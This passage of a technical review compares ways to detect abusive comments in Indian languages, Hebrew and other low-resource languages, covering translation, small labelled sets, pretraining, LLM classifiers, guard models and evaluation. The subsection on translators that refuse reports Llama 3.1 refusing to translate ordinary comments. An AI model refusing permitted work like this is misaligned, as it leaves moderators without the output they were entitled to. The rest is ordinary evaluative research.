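Moderators in India deal with a lot of mixed text, and a classifier that works only on Devanagari would miss much of the abuse. But mixed text can't explain much of the result on MACD, because it makes up less than 4% of the dataset in every language after Gupta and colleagues' filtering. If that is a share of comments, at most about 8% of toxic-harmless pairs include a mixed comment. Even if a classifier ranked all those pairs wrongly, its AUC would fall by no more than about 0.08, which could lower it from 0.80 to 0.72 but not to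 0.42.

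## What improves detection in these languages?

Labelled comments in the language itself help the most, and a few hundred can be enough. A moderator who has none can translate comments into English, use a classifier trained on a neighbouring language, or prompt a large language model to classify them. These options need little or no labelling in the language, but their results vary much more.

### Translating comments into English

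The scores after translation for the six languages are all below 0.5, possibly because the labels were reversed, so the other eleven languages in *Translate, then Detect* are better evidence of how well translation works. The table shows the best AUC for each approach.

| Language | Direct, trained on other data | Translated into English | Direct, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | |
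| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 | |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | |
| Amharic | | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Translation raises the AUC by about 0.1 on average over classifiers trained on data other than the test's own dataset. It helps in every language except Arabic, where the classifier used without translation had been trained on labelled Arabic. Translation also does about as well as classifiers trained on the test's own dataset, though it does worse in Russian and better in Amharic.

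These gains are probably somewhat too high. Bell and colleagues compared the best of many translated combinations with the best of far fewer direct classifiers. The Turkish, Italian, French and Spanish comments come from Jigsaw, the source of toxic-bert's training data, so they differ little from that data once translated. In Ukrainian, a moderator could probably do better than 0.64 without translating by using TextDetox's classifier, which was trained on the same collection as the test comments but has no score in the comparison. The Amharic score of 0.99 is doubtful because it is the highest in the study, even though Amharic has the least web text and the translations came from the small Llama 3.1 8B.

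Translation helps detection more in languages that the system translates well. Bell and colleagues estimated translation quality with COMETKiwi, a model that rates translations without a human reference. The relationship is steeper for NLLB, the dedicated translation model, than for Llama. However, the trend includes the six languages with doubtful scores. COMETKiwi also rated sentences from a general translation benchmark rather than the comments themselves, so a system could score well and still drop insults when translating comments.

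A literally correct translation can still lose the insult. The Bengali insult that became "You're a puppy" presumably calls someone the child of a dog. English speakers rarely use "puppy" as an insult, so an English classifier is unlikely to give the sentence a high score. The Tamil slur that consists of the number 9 would probably score low too.

Other harmful texts depend on local knowledge. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), a dataset in 28 languages, includes 50 to 100 prompts per language that contain no profanity, relate to the local culture and are hard to translate into English. One Thai prompt is a question about the role of a monarch in a country. It looks innocent in English, but criticising the Thai royal family can have legal consequences, and an answer could offend Thai readers. A translator would have to add an explanation to convey this. Dan and colleagues point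 out that translation systems also make the opposite error, turning harmless text toxic.

### Translators that refuse

Bell and colleagues used an automatic detector to find comments that Llama 3.1 had refused to translate, and asked annotators to check a sample. The annotators confirmed all the sampled refusals in Thai and German, 75% in Malayalam and 70% in Ukrainian, but only 40% in Arabic. The detector therefore overstates how often the model refuses in some languages, although the samples could be as small as ten comments.

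Further training on ordinary translation examples made Llama refuse less often in every language. With toxic-bert as the classifier, this training raised the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly ones with plenty of web text. In languages with little web text, the model may translate more comments but still translate them badly.

A model's refusals to rate comments can also help detect toxicity. If the model mostly refuses comments it identifies as likely toxic, a website could send those comments to a human moderator instead of trying to score the refusal text.

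### A few hundred labelled comments

Gupta and colleagues measured how much a small number of labels helps. They fine-tuned encoders on samples of MACD, tested them on comments in the same language, and averaged five runs. The full training sets have about 15,000 to 20,000 comments per language. The table shows accuracy in percent for XLM-R and AbuseXLMR, their version of it with extra pretraining.

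| Encoder | Labelled comments | Hindi | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 100 | 55.8 | 58.2 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| XLM-R | 250 | 69.6 | 72.2 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| XLM-R | 500 | 75.9 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| XLM-R | All | 86.1 | 87.9 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| AbuseXLMR | 100 | 77.3 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 78.2 |
| AbuseXLMR | 500 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
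| AbuseXLMR | All | 88.0 | 88.6 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

With 100 labelled comments, XLM-R does little better than always giving the same answer, which would be right 51 to 55% of the time. With 500, its accuracy is 75 to 80%. That corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.83 to 0.89, if the scores for toxic and non-toxic comments follow normal distributions with equal spread and false positives are about as common as false negatives. CitizenLab's classifier has an AUC of 0.54 to 0.62 with corrected labels.

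MACD's annotators, who were trained moderators, averaged five comments a minute. At that rate, one person would need 100 minutes to label 500 comments. Finding enough abusive comments could take longer, since a random sample contains few. A second person also has to label the same comments to show how consistent the labels are.

MuRIL was pretrained on more Indian text than XLM-R but needs at least as many labeled comments. Its accuracy is 54 to 57% with 100 labeled comments and 75 to 80% with 500. Combining labels from several languages helps slightly. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on all five languages together, accuracy was 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points higher than when they trained on each language separately.

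The main weakness of a small labelled set is that it usually comes from one website. AlephBERT's score fell from 86% on Hebrew Facebook comments to 57% on tweets, so a classifier may need new labels for every site, even within the same language.

### Existing labelled data for Hebrew and the Indian languages

Some developers have already trained classifiers on larger collections. TextDetox released two versions of its 2025 classifier, one of them built on Glot500, an encoder that covers about 500 languages. In Hebrew, the Glot500 version has an F1 of 0.89, about the same as the other version's 0.88, but in Hindi it scores only 0.72, against 0.97. A small DistilBERT model fine-tuned on TextDetox's data does better in Hindi than the Glot500 version, so a shortage of labels can't explain the difference. The choice of encoder or the details of training must matter too, and a moderator can't assume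 that classifiers from the same developer will perform alike.

For Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, Beniwal and colleagues fine-tuned models of three sizes. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Model | Hindi | Telugu | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 82.6 | 88.5 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84.0 | 88.5 | 78.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 86.6 | 88.2 | 79.8 |

Aya Expanse has about 45 times as many weights as mBERT, but it is clearly better only in Hindi. With more than 70,000 labelled texts per language, a small encoder like mBERT is usually good enough and takes much less compute to run on every comment. The labels in this data are based on word lists, which may inflate all the scores.

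Hebrew has a smaller resource of a different kind. In *Towards Safer Hebrew Communication* (2025), Vanetik, Liberov and colleagues paired 600 offensive texts with inoffensive rewrites and found that the pairs help with detection. Both texts in a pair have the same subject, so a classifier can't tell them apart by topic, as it might with collections like the Hebrew tweets about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

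### Pretraining on comments

AbuseXLMR reduces the need for labels. Gupta and colleagues built it by training XLM-R further to predict hidden words in 5 million unlabelled ShareChat comments in more than 15 Indian languages. They chose comments that users had reported or that contained one of their trigger words, so the training data included many insults, misspellings and emojis that are rare in Wikipedia articles.

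With 100 labelled comments, AbuseXLMR classifies 77 to 83% correctly, slightly better than XLM-R with 500. The difference between the two models is also large when the target language has no labels. The table shows accuracy in the four Dravidian languages after training on Hindi. For comparison, the last row shows AbuseXLMR's accuracy after training on the full set in the test language.

| Encoder and training language | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada | Malayalam |
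|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, Hindi | 72.4 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 74.5 |
| MuRIL, Hindi | 75.4 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 67.9 |
| AbuseXLMR, Hindi | 86.7 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| AbuseXLMR, same language | 88.6 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

In Tamil, AbuseXLMR trained on Hindi is only 2 points less accurate than AbuseXLMR trained on about 18,000 labelled Tamil comments. In Telugu, the gap is 10 points. Not every language works as a source, since AbuseXLMR trained on Kannada is only 70% accurate in Hindi, though that is better than XLM-R's 61%.

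Part of the advantage may be specific to ShareChat. Gupta and colleagues took both the pretraining comments (April 2021 to April 2022) and MACD's comments (September 2021 to February 2022) from that site, so the pretraining text may contain some of MACD's test comments, although without their labels. On data from other sites, with full labelled training sets, AbuseXLMR beats XLM-R by 2.1 points in Hindi, 1.8 in Marathi and 0.3 in Bengali. Nobody has tested whether the most striking result, which used only 100 labels, holds on another site.

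Further pretraining doesn't always help. In *Multi-Stage Training for Abusive Comment Detection in Indic Languages*, Rastogi, Ramaneswaran and colleagues (2026) worked with 700,000 comments from the video app Moj. They pretrained XLM-R further on outside datasets in Marathi, Hindi and other languages and saw no improvement. They suspect that XLM-R's fixed vocabulary prevented it from learning new words. But Gupta and colleagues also started from XLM-R and did see gains, so a more likely reason is that further pretraining adds little when there are several hundred thousand labelled comments. On MACD, too, AbuseXLMR's lead over XLM-R shrinks from more than 20 points with 100 labels to between 1 and 3 points with the full training set.

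Rastogi and colleagues got a small improvement by converting comments written in Latin letters to the language's own script and giving XLM-R both versions. This raised its score from 0.880 to 0.882.

### Asking a large language model

A large language model can follow an instruction to classify comments without labelled examples. In *Translate, then Detect*, Llama 3.1 8B labelled both the original comments and its own English translations. Translating first improved its accuracy in six of the seven languages with the least web text. This is a 2025 result for a small model, and if the labels were reversed, at least five of those six improvements would become losses.

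In RTP-LX, de Wynter and colleagues had people rate about 1,100 prompts in each language, including Hebrew and Thai, for eight kinds of harm, then compared ten models' ratings with the human ratings. The models usually detected violence, sexual content and insults, but often missed bias and microaggressions (subtle slights against a group). GPT-4 Turbo agreed most with the human raters after a correction for chance agreement. Llama Guard had the highest raw agreement of the ten but came close to last after the correction, so ranking the models by raw agreement alone would have been misleading.

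A newer model still performs poorly on real traffic. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. The tweets were in eight languages, none of them among the six. Only 0.29% were hateful. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets, but few of the tweets it flagged were hateful. Detectors did especially badly outside the European languages.

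The best-scoring classifiers, including Perspective, had the same problem, but they ranked tweets well. On average, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Out of 100,000 tweets, roughly 145 of the 290 hateful ones would be among the top 3,200. Fewer than one in 20 of those 3,200 would be hateful, which is far too few for automatic removal, but a person who read them all would find half of the hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using classifiers to select tweets for people to review, and leaving the decision to remove them to people.

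### Guard models

Developers fine-tune guard models such as Llama Guard 3 to label chatbot requests and replies as safe or unsafe. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 catches only 29% of the harmful prompts in RTP-LX across languages, although 95% of the prompts it flags are harmful. On another multilingual set, PolyGuardPrompts, it catches 58%. The 8-billion-weight SingGuard model has an average F1 of 0.89 on these two sets, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 may miss some RTP-LX prompts because it is designed mainly to detect dangerous requests, while those prompts are often the beginnings of rude sentences from Reddit.

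For Indian languages, *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Google's 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on about 25,000 examples in each of ten languages. It compared the resulting model with CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard model. The table shows F1 scores for users' requests.

| Language | CultureGuard | IndicGuard | IndicGuard, culture-specific requests only |
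|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.831 | 0.887 | 0.849 |
| Tamil | 0.818 | 0.872 | 0.844 |
| Telugu | 0.813 | 0.881 | 0.846 |
| Kannada | 0.816 | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Malayalam | 0.789 | 0.874 | 0.846 |

IndicGuard scores 0.891 in English, so the Dravidian languages are at most 2 points behind. It also works in languages it wasn't trained on, with scores from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali. These results show that a fairly small model can classify Dravidian text well after training. They are weaker evidence for performance on social media, because Google Translate produced most of the training and test examples from English or Hindi. Such text has few of the misspellings, slang words and mixed scripts that people use in comments.

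IndicGuard's reported false alarm rate of zero on XSTest is probably wrong. Bramhecha and colleagues report that the model flagged none of the harmless requests, 58.57% of the harmful ones, and 58.44% of all requests. These figures are consistent only if almost every request was counted as harmful, since 263 is 58.57% of 449 and 58.44% of 450. But XSTest has 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones. If the model flagged 263 requests, at least 63 of them must have been harmless, which makes the false alarm rate 25% or more. A mistake in reading the labels would explain the discrepancy.

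### Does English safety training reach other languages?

Developers mostly use English data to train language models to refuse harmful requests. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that training affects how models with 7 to 8 billion weights represent harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

They started from a set of English questions that a chatbot should not answer. Google Translate produced a version in each language, and native speakers corrected it. The speakers then wrote a second version with local references and natural phrasing. For each model, Oppong and colleagues averaged the internal vectors of harmful English requests and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result, $r_{\text{en}}$, is the direction in which harm moves an English request. They calculated the same difference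 $r_\ell$ for each language $\ell$ and measured how much of the English movement it contains:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means that harm moves requests as far along the English direction as it does in English. Zero means no movement along that direction, and a negative value means movement the opposite way. The table shows results for the literal translations, measured at the models' 16th layer.

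| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retains more than a tenth of the English signal. Using local references changes these figures by about 3 points at most, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main problem. The models also rarely refused. On average, they gave a combined probability of only about 1% to a list of standard refusals in English and the local language, though they could have refused in other words.

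A toxicity detector could still work in these languages despite this result. A small movement can give a high AUC if the spread within each group is also small, and a detector trained on a few labelled examples could use a different direction. The study concerns requests that a chatbot should refuse, not insults in comments, and it covers neither the six languages nor larger models. But it shows why a moderator shouldn't assume that a model's good behaviour in English carries over to Tamil or Hebrew.

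### Checking a classifier before use

A moderator needs labelled comments in every language to check a classifier, even one that needs no labels for training. These comments should come from the website where the classifier will run. A purely random sample is impractical when abuse is rare. At the rate in Tonneau and colleagues' tweets, finding 100 hateful ones would mean labelling about 34,000. The moderator can instead look for toxic examples among reported comments and draw the harmless ones at random. Equal numbers of each are fine for measuring the AUC. Abuse in reported comments may be easier to spot than other abuse, which would make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

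With 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments, a classifier that guesses gets an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58 in about 95% of samples. With 500 of each, the range narrows to 0.46–0.54. A simple way to estimate a 95% confidence interval for a real classifier is to draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled comments, allowing repeats, and recalculate the AUC. The interval is the middle 95% of the results after a thousand repetitions. If it includes 0.5, the sample isn't enough evidence that the classifier does better than guessing in that language.

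An AUC clearly below 0.5 is a reason to check how the data and the classifier code their labels. TextDetox's classifier labels toxic comments 1, while MACD reportedly labels abusive comments 0. Scores can also be confusing. Beniwal and colleagues print a sample reply from their detector that marks *tu bohot ganda hai* (roughly "you are very dirty" in Hindi) as toxic with a confidence of 78.24 but lists its "toxicity" as 21.76. The two numbers add up to 100, so the "toxicity" field seems to contain the probability that the comment is harmless, and ranking comments by it would reverse their order. Someone who speaks the language could find either mistake within minutes by reading ten comments with each label and the ten with the highest scores.

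Individual labels can also be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues reviewed their model's mistakes and estimated that 9 to 10% of the labels in the Moj data are incorrect. To test this, they trained XLM-R only on the comments an earlier model had misclassified, and it predicted the opposite label for 98% of the samples. This is weak evidence, because a model trained only on another model's mistakes would learn to contradict it even if every label were correct. Asking a second person to label the same comments is a better test.

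The last step is to set a threshold for each language. This hardly matters for a model trained with plenty of labels in every language. Separate thresholds raised Rastogi and colleagues' score only from 0.8996 to 0.9000. It can matter much more for a classifier trained without labels in the language.

The threshold for flagging a comment also has to suit the share of comments that are actually abusive. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 88% of abusive comments and 88% of harmless ones, roughly AbuseXLMR's accuracy on MACD's Hindi comments. If 1% of a site's comments are abusive, then out of every 10,000 comments it would flag 88 of the 100 abusive ones and 1,188 harmless ones, so only 7% of the flagged comments would be abusive. Ordinary comments contain fewer strong words than MACD's harmless ones, so there should be fewer false alarms in practice. Running the classifier on a few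 thousand recent comments in each language would show how many it flags at each threshold, and moderators can then choose a threshold that flags no more comments than they have time to read.
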